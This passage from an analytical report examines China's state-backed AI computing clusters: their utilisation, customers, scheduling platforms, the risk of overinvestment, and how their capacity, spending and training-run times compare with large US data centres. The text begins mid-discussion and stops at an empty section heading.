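Americans also disagree about whether to sell China the chips. Huang argues that a ban on Nvidia's sales would strengthen Chinese competitors by giving them the market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will develop its own chips anyway, and that selling it American ones would only help it in the meantime. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. Beijing's import limits support Amodei's view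 on one point. The government kept restricting American chips when it could have had more of them, so access alone has not made it give up on independence.

Beijing's limits on buying H200s put Chinese AI developers at a considerable disadvantage. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, their combined arithmetic speed matched that of about 740,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, more than Huawei reportedly planned to make in all of 2026. The H200s also had faster memory and needed less new software. Several companies took about 10,000 each when Beijing allowed it, which suggests that they wanted them, since they could have spent the money on Chinese chips.

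Beijing can answer that the supply was unreliable, and events in 2025 and 2026 support this. Washington stopped the H20 with little warning, and Nvidia later stopped the H200 without explaining why. But chips already in a data centre keep working when deliveries stop, so a country that expects to lose access has good reason to buy as many as it can first while developing its own. Limiting imports makes more sense if officials think companies would otherwise put off adapting their software to Chinese chips indefinitely.

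A less costly policy would require Chinese chips where they already work well, especially for inference, and let developers train on whatever they can get. DeepSeek reportedly divided its work this way by choice. Operators of public clusters could also reduce lock-in by buying from several manufacturers on the condition that the same code runs on all their chips. Otherwise, a city that fills its centre with one company's chips will find it expensive to switch, even to a better Chinese chip.

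## Who uses the clusters, and how much capacity stands idle?

State-backed clusters serve mainly researchers, public bodies, state-owned firms and small companies. Judging by their published papers, the developers of China's best-known AI models mostly train on their own machines or rent from commercial suppliers. Many public centres can't find enough customers. The best estimate for 2025 is that customers used 37 percent of the card-hours on offer (one accelerator available for one hour), while the large private clouds were short of accelerators.

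### The customers

No agency publishes a breakdown of who uses the clusters, so the evidence comes from individual centres and platforms. The national supercomputing network has a million users, mostly scientists running small jobs. Local centres depend more on public services and nearby firms. In Lichuan, the small mountain city in Hubei, the company GEOVIS Raywin receives satellite data at a ground station next to the AI centre and processes it in the centre. Its general manager told Xinhua that being so close makes the work cheaper and more efficient. This is a sensible use of a small centre, because the data arrives in Lichuan anyway.

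Small firms can also buy computing through an online market on the China computing platform. United Daily News's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 more than 10,000 companies had registered as users and over 200 suppliers offered some 2,000 products. Registering costs little, so these numbers are a better measure of interest than of use. United Daily News also reported that MIIT started a campaign in April to bring affordable computing to small firms by the end of 2028, with manufacturing, education, agriculture and finance first.

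Some owners find customers much more easily than others. In the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, Guo (2026), an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, gives the three state telecoms operators 28 percent of the market, public clouds 25 percent and specialised computing companies 22 percent. That leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments. The operators as a whole make a profit. Most of the idle capacity belongs to the local platforms, smaller specialised companies and owners of older data centres.

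### Models trained on state-backed clusters

Several large models were trained on state-backed clusters. The best-documented early ones come from Pengcheng Laboratory, a public research institute in Shenzhen. Huawei, the laboratory and other partners trained the language model PanGu-α on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, according to their 2021 paper. In September 2024 China Telecom announced that it had trained two models entirely on Chinese chips, one with a trillion parameters.

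| Model | Parameters | Developer | Where it trained | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | 200 billion | Huawei, Pengcheng Laboratory and partners | Pengcheng Laboratory | 2,048 Ascend 910s |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) | 260 billion | Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory | The laboratory and Baidu | Ascend 910s and Nvidia V100s |
| TeleChat2-115B (2024) | 115 billion | China Telecom | China Telecom | Chinese chips, maker not named |
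| Unnamed model (2024) | 1 trillion | China Telecom | China Telecom | Chinese chips, maker not named |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own cluster | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | Moonshot | Owner not named | Nvidia H800s |

The state-backed models show that the clusters can handle large training runs. But in three of the four cases the developer owned the cluster or was a partner of its owner, and in the fourth, Baidu contributed its own machines. So none of the four cases is evidence that an independent company chose a public cluster over the alternatives.

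DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an investment firm that had already built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s for its own use. Alibaba trains its Qwen models on its own cloud. Zhipu, which sells models to companies and government bodies, rents much of its computing, and computing services are its largest research expense, according to its listing prospectus. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image model trained on Ascend chips. The model has about 16 billion parameters, and training it was a much smaller job than training a leading language model.

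Renting makes it hard to say how far these companies depend on the state. A start-up that rents from China Telecom's cloud is using a state-owned cluster, but developers rarely name the owner of the machines they rent. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2, for example, gives the type of chip but not the owner. The large companies also rent abroad. Saige Dadao (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, an article from a Chinese business account, reports that Chinese investors account for a third of the $49 billion of computing investment in the Malaysian state of Johor. Companies that rent abroad while centres at home are empty evidently can't use what those centres have.

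### How much stands idle

Complaints about idle centres began before most of the clusters existed. By September 2024, Chinese media investigations had found too much capacity, too few skilled operators and overestimated demand, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*. A month later, The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a report from China's State Information Centre that put CPU use in privately held servers below 5 percent. That figure covers ordinary processors in companies' own machine rooms, although it is often quoted in discussions of AI.

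The most dramatic estimate, that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused, became widely known in March 2025 through the American magazine MIT Technology Review. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that the magazine took the figure from Chinese news outlets and spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. By mid-2026 the bank JPMorgan was citing a much broader estimate, that up to 80 percent of all China's data centres might be idle. Guancha, a Chinese news site, objected that this lumps together AI centres, supercomputers and ordinary web hosting. The 80 percent figure is best treated as an anecdote about new centres at the low point of the market.

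In July 2025, Reuters reported that China's state planner was assessing data centres nationwide. Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter and a document, according to Malay Mail (2025). According to Developing Telecoms' summary of the same report, investors had cancelled more than 100 projects in 2024 and utilisation was as low as 20 to 30 percent.

According to CAICT, China's AI centres had about 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 percent. This measures time, so a card counts as used even if its program runs inefficiently.

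CAICT's count probably leaves out most of the machines that companies keep for themselves. Its 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 cards running all year, at 8,760 hours each. But China's official AI capacity averaged roughly 1,000 EFLOPS in 2025, which would require a million cards as fast as an H100, or more if they are slower. The 36.8 percent utilization rate therefore applies to less than half of the country's accelerators, presumably those offered to outside customers. Guo concludes from it that more than 60 percent of China's AI computing lies idle, but the data cover too little of the country's capacity to show that.

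In 2026 Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, gave a figure of under 30 percent that counts both idle chips and working chips that run below their peak speed. According to Huxiu, a business news site, Zhang multiplies a centre's nominal capacity by 0.6 for how fast the chips run when they are working and by 0.5 for how fully they are loaded, which gives 30 percent. Huxiu concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing is wasted. By Zhang's numbers, idle chips account for 50 of those 70 yuan, and working chips that fall short of their theoretical peak account for the other 20. Every cluster has this second loss. Meta's chips, though not idle, reached only about 40 percent of their theoretical maximum when the company trained Llama 3.

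| Figure | Date | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Early 2025 | Chinese media | Newly built computing resources |
| As low as 20–30% | July 2025 | Reuters | Use at the weakest data centres |
| 36.8% | 2025 | CAICT | Card-hours used, out of those on offer |
| Under 30% | 2026 | Zhang Jin, Tencent Cloud | Work done, out of the theoretical maximum |
| 71.4% | June 2026 | Study Times, a Party newspaper | Rack space in use |

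The rack figure is the highest because a rack counts as full once it holds equipment, whether or not anyone uses it. The figure also covers ordinary data centres. Guo contrasts China's 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North America, but the North American rate measures space that owners haven't let. The 28.6 percent of Chinese rack space that was empty in June 2026 is a closer equivalent, and it is still far above the North American rate. The empty space is unevenly spread, with only seven provinces having filled more than 75 percent of their racks.

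### Why centres stand idle

Local officials have more to gain from building a centre than from filling it. According to Saige Dadao, the regional targets behind the rush to build are based on money invested, racks installed and petaflops, whereas operators earn money from card-hours sold. A mayor can open a centre within one term, but it may take longer to learn whether it is profitable. In 2024 China had 458 tenders for AI computing projects, some from very small places. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre for 1.5 billion yuan ($221 million).

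Long construction times made this worse. A data centre usually takes two to three years to build, so the centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 were based on expectations from 2022 and 2023. Many planners had expected dozens of companies to train their own large models, but most of those companies had little reason to do so once good free models became available. TechSpot reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from up to 180,000 yuan ($26,000) to 75,000 yuan ($11,000) by early 2025, and that some owners left machines off rather than run them at a loss.

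A centre with few customers can hardly survive at such prices. Guancha describes a western centre with about 1,000 cards that had filled less than half of its racks and used under 30 percent of its installed servers. It cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. If customers use 1,000 cards for 30 percent of the year, the running costs come to 11.4 yuan ($1.70) per card-hour. At the early 2025 price, an H100 earned 12.8 yuan ($1.90) per hour, which leaves almost nothing to pay for the chips, and a weaker card would earn less.

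Usage also depends heavily on the choice of chips. Guo says centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run close to full, while most centres with lesser-known brands stand idle because customers would have to adapt their programs without good software tools. In November 2026, Study Times, published by the Central Party School, similarly criticised companies backed by local governments for securing an "entry ticket" to the industry by buying mid- and low-end chips that couldn't keep up with large models, according to etnet. A city may still have met its petaflop target in full with such chips.

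The link between a centre's size and its idle capacity is less clear than critics suggest. A small centre can't train a large model, and Guo reports that most centres with fewer than 500 cards lose money in price wars. But the best centres of around 1,000 cards reach 60 to 85 percent utilisation by serving both training and inference, while clusters of 10,000 cards or more reach only 25 to 40 percent. The comparison is rough because Guo combines data from several institutions, which may not all measure the same thing. Still, it suggests that building only large clusters wouldn't solve the problem of idle capacity.

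Skill in running the machines may explain part of the difference. United Daily News quotes Wang Yue, who heads CAICT's work on computing centres, as saying that clusters with the same hardware deliver different amounts of useful computing. The amount depends on how engineers divide up a job, avoid congestion between chips and recover from failures. Guancha claims that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 cards can do less than a well-tuned one of 200. Guo complains that many local owners behave like property developers who put up a building and wait for tenants. Companies increasingly want a supplier that will get their model running and fix it when it breaks.

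Older data centres often supply too little power per rack for AI servers and cost a lot to convert, according to a September 2026 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). Xuchang's 8-kilowatt racks are an example. China can therefore have empty racks and still be short of places for AI servers.

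Distance explains some of the western surplus. According to Guo, western China had 32.6 percent of AI capacity in June 2026 but only 11 percent of demand, while the east had 55.9 percent of capacity and 74 percent of demand. Guo also cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, five times the official maximum between a province and the hubs. Both figures may be right, because the official one probably describes the dedicated links, while many customers use the ordinary internet.

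### What inference demand changed in 2026

Demand recovered strongly in 2026 as more people and companies used AI models. China's daily token use rose from 140 trillion in March to several hundred trillion by July, according to a National Bureau of Statistics spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said hardly any cards in the company's cloud were idle. Huxiu puts utilisation on the leading platforms at 90 to 95 percent, with some orders already extending into 2028.

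Guo reports that revenue from AI computing services also grew at the state operators, by 130 percent at China Mobile and 95 percent at China Telecom in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that their clusters became fuller, because the companies were also adding machines. China's total AI capacity grew by 177 percent over the year to June, faster than either company's revenue.

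Higher demand for inference does not fill every centre either. It mainly benefits sites that are close to users and have well-supported chips, and Study Times still reported a risk of surplus in traditional low-power racks. The 36.8 percent figure is for 2025, but commentators were still repeating it in October 2026 as if it were current. Without a newer count of card-hours, it is unclear whether the weaker public centres have recovered.

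Some claims of a shortage are also poorly founded. Guo compares China's capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS in June with an expected demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for the year and finds a gap of about 17 percent. But Global Times makes clear that the second figure is a forecast of China's capacity, not of demand, by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur. China's capacity passed that forecast in September. Better evidence of a shortage of advanced chips is that companies with the money to buy them couldn't get them.

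Inland sites can do well, as in Ulanqab, the city in Inner Mongolia that Xi visited in October. Electricity is cheap there, and signals take less than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). By the end of June, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others had brought 89 data centre projects to the city, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), as Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* (2026) reports. The total evidently includes planned spending. Many of these companies came to build for their own use or for existing customers, which is much safer than opening a centre and then looking for users.

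### How the platforms match jobs to machines

The government's main remedy for idle capacity is to connect the centres and send them work. A centre registers its machines with a platform, which gives each resource a digital identifier so that software can find it. MIIT's platform had issued 11.98 million of these identifiers by the end of September 2026, United Daily News reported. The platform tracks which machines are free, and when a customer describes a job, the platform or its staff find a suitable centre. Staff at a data centre in Jianyang, near Chengdu, used such a platform to match a technology company's urgent training job to available capacity, according to Xinhua's feature on the network. That platform offers about 10,000P.

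Officials have also proposed a "computing bank", in which a company deposits idle capacity and either earns money from it or draws on someone else's capacity later. Ying Zhiwei, a vice-president of the chipmaker Hygon, pointed out that the bank needs a common unit of value. Huawei's 910C is faster than Nvidia's H20 at arithmetic but not at producing a chatbot's answers, so the exchange rate between them depends on the job.

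Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names delay and mixed hardware as the main obstacles to matching jobs with spare capacity. Guo writes that a national system of connected nodes reaches 578 pools of computing in all 31 provinces, but that combining different makers' chips sharply lowers their efficiency. For now, a platform works best when it can send a whole job to one centre with the right chips.

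Official statements about the platforms' reach refer to different things, of which monitoring is the broadest. By August 2026 the national platform monitored over 60 percent of the country's computing capacity, a figure People's Daily also used in a September headline. In July, Xinhua's feature had put the monitored share of AI computing at about 70 percent. The two figures may not be comparable, but 70 percent of March's official AI capacity and 60 percent of June's both come to about 1,310 EFLOPS, so the share may have fallen because new centres opened faster than the platform connected them.

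Far less capacity is available through a platform. MIIT's service platform had gathered only 14 percent of AI capacity by the end of September, and the National Data Administration's could allot 7 percent at the end of 2025. Low coverage isn't necessarily a failure, because Alibaba has no reason to offer chips that its own customers already use. These totals don't measure whether the platforms bring paying customers to the half-empty local centres, which matters more than overall coverage.

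Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, told Xinhua that sharing work between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised the utilisation of "the whole network" from under 50 percent to full. He probably meant the national supercomputing network, for which his company supplies machines. He didn't say which kind of utilisation he meant or over what period, and Sugon has a commercial interest in the claim. A large cluster can't stay completely full for long, because some cards are always under repair or waiting for a job to start.

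Scheduling alone also can't produce such a rise. If two centres have 1,000 cards each and are each half full, moving all the work to one fills it but empties the other, so together they are still at 50 percent. The average rises only if the platform finds more customers or places jobs that a busy centre would have turned away. Cao's claim is believable for one popular site at a busy time, though demand may explain as much of the improvement there as scheduling does.

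### Waste, or building ahead of demand?

In July 2025 Xi Jinping named AI, computing power and electric vehicles and asked a Party conference, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?", according to Saxena in *China’s Xi Issues Rare Warning on Over-Investment in EVs, AI*. In Ulanqab on 16 October 2026, he again warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, in which rivals spend more and more without getting ahead, Ginger River reports. He also said that the industry had broad prospects and told regions to build on their own strengths. Ulanqab has cheap power and many large customers, so his warning there was probably aimed at places that have neither.

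Study Times repeated the warning on 25 November. If a local centre can't earn back what it costs, The Korea Times quotes the newspaper as arguing, the losses will weigh on local state-owned capital and could create wider financial risks. Beijing has good reason to keep computing centres from adding to local governments' hidden debts. It has spent years reducing them, from 14.3 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion) at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion ($956 billion) two years later.

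Defenders of early building compare idle centres to "dark fibre", the optical cable that telecoms companies lay before anyone needs it. An article in Sixth Tone makes this comparison and argues that owners can convert their centres to other services, and that start-ups in poorer regions can now rent a great deal of computing cheaply. The growth in token use since 2024 supports the case for building early, because the shortage in 2026 would have been worse if the government had stopped all building during the slump.

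But accelerators lose value much faster than cable. If demand at a centre that is 37 percent full grows by 50 percent a year, the centre takes about two and a half years to fill, assuming no rival opens nearby with newer chips. That is half the working life of a five-year card. Huxiu warns that rapid new generations could shorten the useful life of AI equipment to under two years, but Guo reports that some high-end cards still fetch 70 percent of their original price after five years. Scarcity probably explains the difference, because buyers in a shortage will pay for used cards that everyone knows how to program, but not for cards that nobody wanted when they were new.

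A city could limit the risk by finishing the hall first and ordering accelerators once tenants have signed, although that is harder when chips are scarce and delivery is uncertain. Even the hall may not need to be started long in advance. In the fastest case Guo found, builders in Wuhu put up a data centre from prefabricated modules in nine months.

Changing how Beijing judges local officials might do more than another warning. If it judged a city by card-hours sold instead of petaflops installed, the mayor would have a reason to ask customers which chips they wanted before buying any. Beijing would need to count only sales to customers who pay with their own money, because a city could otherwise raise its sales figures with vouchers and orders from its own companies.

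## How do the clusters compare with the largest private clusters in the United States?

In November 2026, the largest American AI site had about twelve times the computing power of the largest known Chinese one, and thirty to fifty times that of the state-backed cluster in Zhengzhou. The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller, roughly five- to sevenfold. China could probably supply the electricity for sites as large as the American ones, but it lacks the chips to fill them. Joining distant clusters into one helps less than its advocates suggest.

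### The largest sites

The best public data on single sites come from Epoch AI, an American research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. For each site, it gives the electrical power available to the computing equipment and the computing power in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips, according to its *AI Chip Owners*.

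| Site | Owner or user of the chips | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
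| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft and OpenAI | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| VNET Bayin, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |
| Zhengzhou core node, Henan | National supercomputing network | About 90–150 | 30,000–50,000 | About 330 |
| China Mobile Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | China Mobile | No estimate | About 7,000 | No estimate |

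The figures in the last two rows are converted from 16-bit speeds. Sugon's cards in Zhengzhou do about 490 trillion operations per second, half as many as an H100, and the range in that row covers 60,000 to 100,000 cards. Yicai's *China Mobile opens world's biggest super computing hub run by global carrier* reports that China Mobile's centre opened in April 2024 with about 20,000 cards, 85 percent of them Chinese, and a speed of 6.7 EFLOPS. It was the world's largest AI centre run by a telecoms company, and it has half a percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

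The state is involved in the biggest Chinese sites but did not build them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus of the data centre company VNET, which signed the project with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, part of a state-owned group. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but marks this as speculation.

All these estimates are rough. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If Colossus 2 were smaller by that factor and the Ulanqab campus larger by it, Colossus 2 would still be six times as large. For Chinese sites, the type of chip is even harder to establish than the power. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents,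 while its power hardly changed. Epoch AI had concluded that the buildings held far fewer of Huawei's 910C chips than it had thought, and many of Nvidia's slow H20s. A similar discovery at Ulanqab, China's largest site, would change its estimate just as much.

A site may also contain several clusters working on separate jobs. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre even if no fast network connects them, and three companies share Colossus 2. The largest American training cluster therefore probably has well under 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Chinese training clusters may likewise be smaller than the campuses that house them.

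The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites has widened quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Ulanqab campus reached its present size in December 2025, when the record was 470,000 H100 equivalents, less than four times the campus's computing power. Over the next eleven months, the record tripled while the campus did not grow. The state's own cluster in Zhengzhou is smaller than the Google site that held the American record in August 2024, which had 80,000 H100 equivalents.

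If construction stays on schedule, the gap will narrow again. Epoch AI expects the Ulanqab campus to reach 388,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projected in August that the American site would have 1,824,000 by early 2027, less than five times the Ulanqab figure. But the Ulanqab expansion, which is for a single customer, would take about 345,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, more than half of what Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

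DeepSeek plans a site of roughly a gigawatt in the same city, which would partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The planned order is for 160,000 chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. Depending on the model, these would equal about 80,000 to 130,000 H100s, so DeepSeek would begin with a cluster two or three times as powerful as the one in Zhengzhou but still small by American standards. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI expects, is due to have 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028.

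### National totals

Comparing only the largest sites leaves out the computing power at smaller ones. Pilz and colleagues tried to count all large AI systems by searching company announcements, the TOP500 list and a database of notable AI models for systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They kept those with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The United States had about 75 percent of these systems' combined peak speed in March 2025, and China had 15 percent.

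The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, although it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Low coverage does not distort the country shares if it is equally low everywhere, and Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) is more cautious and treats Epoch AI's Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and Chinese owners disclose little. If Pilz and colleagues found Chinese systems half as often as American ones, the corrected shares would be about 65 percent for the United States and 26 percent for China.

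Later estimates avoid much of this problem by counting chips instead of sites, since customs records and company accounts cover chips even when their location is unknown. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China, a gap of about sevenfold. Tao, whose figures are a year older, cites a RAND view that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

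The most detailed count for China alone is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, added up every route by which Chinese companies get chips:

| Origin of the chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, mostly from Nvidia | About 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | About 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
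| Made by Chinese companies | About 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | About 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by then. Chinese companies could use at least an eighth of these, or 9 percent if chips rented abroad are excluded, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Smuggling is a major uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, nearly 50 percent higher than Zakaria's.

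In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two didn't compare figures until they had finished, which makes the agreement more impressive. Corvino nevertheless calls his method less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

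Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and sites abroad. This seems mistaken, because the chips in a Malaysian data centre exchange data mainly with each other during training, so the distance to Beijing matters very little. The new American rules on remote access are a much greater obstacle.

Ownership is also more concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the systems in their dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. China's public clusters therefore compete with a handful of companies, each of which can concentrate on a few very large sites.

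### Do 2,592 EFLOPS equal 2.6 million H100s?

China's official AI capacity in September 2026 was 2,592 EFLOPS, which would equal 2.62 million H100s at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each. This assumes officials count "dense" 16-bit arithmetic, not the "sparse" speeds, twice as high, that chips reach by skipping zeros. If operators reported sparse 16-bit speeds or dense 8-bit speeds, the total would equal 1.3 million H100s. If they reported sparse 8-bit speeds, it would equal 650,000.

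The official total for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, equals 1.61 million H100s if it measures dense 16-bit speeds. That falls between Zakaria's two totals for chips inside China, most of them acquired by that date, which are equivalent to 1.36 million H100s without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. If the official total measured sparse or 8-bit speeds, which are twice as high, it would equal only 0.8 million H100s, less than the 1.15 million obtained by adding Zakaria's lowest estimates. The official total therefore seems to be 16-bit, as labeled, and operators apparently report dense speeds.

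Inner Mongolia provides a second, smaller test of the two readings. The region had 277 EFLOPS of AI capacity in May 2026, according to Trivium China (2026). On the dense 16-bit reading, that is 280,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for the VNET and Huawei campuses there totalled about 164,000 in mid-May, which leaves a plausible 116,000 for the region's many other data centres. On the lower reading, the whole region would have had 140,000, fewer than these two campuses alone.

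The September figure is harder to confirm. Official capacity grew by about 1,000 EFLOPS in nine months, which is more than all the Chinese-made AI chips in Zakaria's count combined. Worldwide sales make this growth somewhat more plausible. 2.62 million H100 equivalents would be 10 percent of a world stock of 26 million, and chip companies had already sold 20 million by the end of 2025. It is still unclear whether China could have obtained so many chips in nine months under export controls and its own import limits, so 2.6 million is safer to treat as an upper limit than as a count.

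Even at its upper limit, China's official total for all public and private AI centres is only slightly higher than the 2.49 million H100 equivalents of Colossus 2 and Abilene combined. OpenAI alone has access to about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is slightly more than China's entire official capacity at the end of 2025.

### Spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, 84 percent more than in 2024. Quartz (2026) reported in May that projections for 2026 ranged from $600 billion to $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned spending by the four companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan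 to $195–205 billion. Amazon and Alphabet alone now plan to spend as much in 2026 as all four companies did in 2025.

The NDRC's estimate for China's computing network averages $118 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four American companies plan to spend. The highest 2026 estimates for Chinese private companies and the state operators total about $170 billion, a little under a quarter of the American figure. None of these sums covers AI clusters alone, and the American companies, like ByteDance and Alibaba, spend part of their money in other countries. The state operators' own investment, at most about $22 billion in 2026, is 3 percent of the American figure.

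The American build-out depends on investors' patience. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, while the NDRC's average would be about 0.6 percent of China's GDP. If investors lost confidence in AI, American spending could fall sharply, whereas Beijing can tell state-owned companies to keep building. So far American companies have kept raising their plans, while Alibaba's chief executive spoke of lowering long-term targets.

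### How long a large training run takes

The practical meaning of these gaps is easiest to see in the time a cluster needs to train a large model:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

A training run of 5×10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would take the Zhengzhou cluster 394 days if it has 100,000 cards in operation, each card can do at most 4.9×10^14 operations per second, and the run achieves 30 percent of that maximum. Under these assumptions, the cluster does 1.47×10^19 useful operations per second and needs 3.4×10^7 seconds to finish the run.

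| Cluster | Days at 20% of peak speed | Days at 30% | Days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 Sugon cards | 984 | 656 | 492 |
| 100,000 Sugon cards | 590 | 394 | 295 |
| 100,000 Huawei 910Cs | 362 | 241 | 181 |
| 100,000 Nvidia B200s | 129 | 86 | 64 |
| All of Stargate Abilene | 29 | 19 | 14 |

The share of peak speed is the most uncertain number. Meta achieved about 40 percent with Llama 3, but larger clusters usually do worse because they spend more time on communication and repairs. A run on 100,000 chips as reliable as Meta's would stop every half hour. If each restart took 15 minutes, the cluster would lose half its time, so builders at this scale have to either restart within a minute or two or keep the run going without the broken parts.

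Chinese clusters also have software problems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A fair comparison might therefore use 20 to 30 percent for Zhengzhou and 30 to 40 percent for Abilene. Zhengzhou would then need 13 to 19 months and Abilene two to three weeks.

OpenAI is unlikely to use all of Abilene for one training run. With a third of the site, a run would take about six to eight weeks, which is still short enough to find a mistake and start again. At Zhengzhou, a mistake discovered after the run would set the project back more than a year. Engineers also need chips for hundreds of smaller experiments before a large run, and a site with ten times the capacity can handle those experiments and a large run at the same time.

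The gap may widen further as developers do more of their training at 8-bit precision. The 910C can't gain as much from this as Nvidia's chips because it lacks the necessary number format, which Huawei planned to add with its 950 series.

But DeepSeek-V3, the model that made its developer famous, needed less than a hundredth of the 5×10^26 operations in the example. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3×10^24 operations. At 30 percent of peak speed, 100,000 Sugon cards could do that in under three days. For models of that size, Zhengzhou's lack of suitable software and customers is a bigger problem than any shortage of chips.

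The delivery company Meituan may already have run a larger test of Chinese hardware. It claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If those chips were about as fast as Sugon's and achieved 30 percent of their peak, they would have performed 1.2×10^26 operations in six months, a quarter of the total in the example. The hardware could therefore have done what Meituan claims, provided that the company's engineers kept so many chips working together for months.

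### Can scattered clusters act as one?

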